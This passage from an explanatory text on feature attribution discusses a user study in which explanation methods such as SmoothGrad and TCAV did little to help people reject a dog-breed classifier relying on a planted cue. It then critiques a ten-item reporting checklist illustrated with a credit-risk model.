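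Even accurate scores may not improve people's decisions. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some classifiers relied on a planted cue, and only some participants knew that this was possible. The control group saw predictions without explanations. The others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, SmoothGrad maps, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept.

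| Median rating | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: model using the cue | Warned: normal model | Warned: model using the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people somewhat more doubtful of the faulty model, but their median rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting it. The only people who rejected the model were those who had received a warning and saw TCAV results. The husky experiment with LIME was more encouraging, but its cue, snow, was easy to see.

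Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which attribution maps helped people no more than similar training images did. This suggests that, to justify using attributions, researchers should compare them with simpler aids as well as with no help, and measure whether people make better decisions rather than whether they find the scores convincing.

### What to report

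Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist and illustrate it with a model of credit risk:

| What to state | Their example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Gradient-boosted trees, probability of default |
| Features | The 14 columns of the credit data |
| Baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| Value function or perturbations | Marginal |
| Path, coalitions or sampling | TreeSHAP's exact algorithm |
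| Axioms satisfied | Shapley's axioms, among others |
| Samples, seeds and error | Exact calculation, no sampling error |
| Randomisation test | Passed, with a similarity below 0.1 to the scores after randomising |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 for noise with σ = 0.1 |
| Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

This is short enough to include with any set of scores, but some entries need more detail. Gradient-boosted classifiers usually sum their trees' outputs to get the log-odds, and TreeSHAP's exact algorithm applies to that sum. A reader needs to know whether the scores explain the log-odds or the probability, and how the analyst converted one to the other. "No sampling error" is true only for those 1,000 records.

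The infidelity figure is also hard to interpret on its own. If the output is a probability, a mean squared error of 0.012 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points. Reporting the infidelity of all-zero scores too would show whether the attribution predicts changes better than assuming no change. The example also omits a stability result, which is on the checklist.

For image maps, the report should state whether the analyst took absolute values, smoothed the scores or hid the small ones, because each can change what a reader sees. It should also state what claim the scores are meant to support, because a claim that income contributed most to an applicant's predicted risk, compared with a particular set of 1,000 records, needs different evidence from a claim that a higher income would have led to approval.
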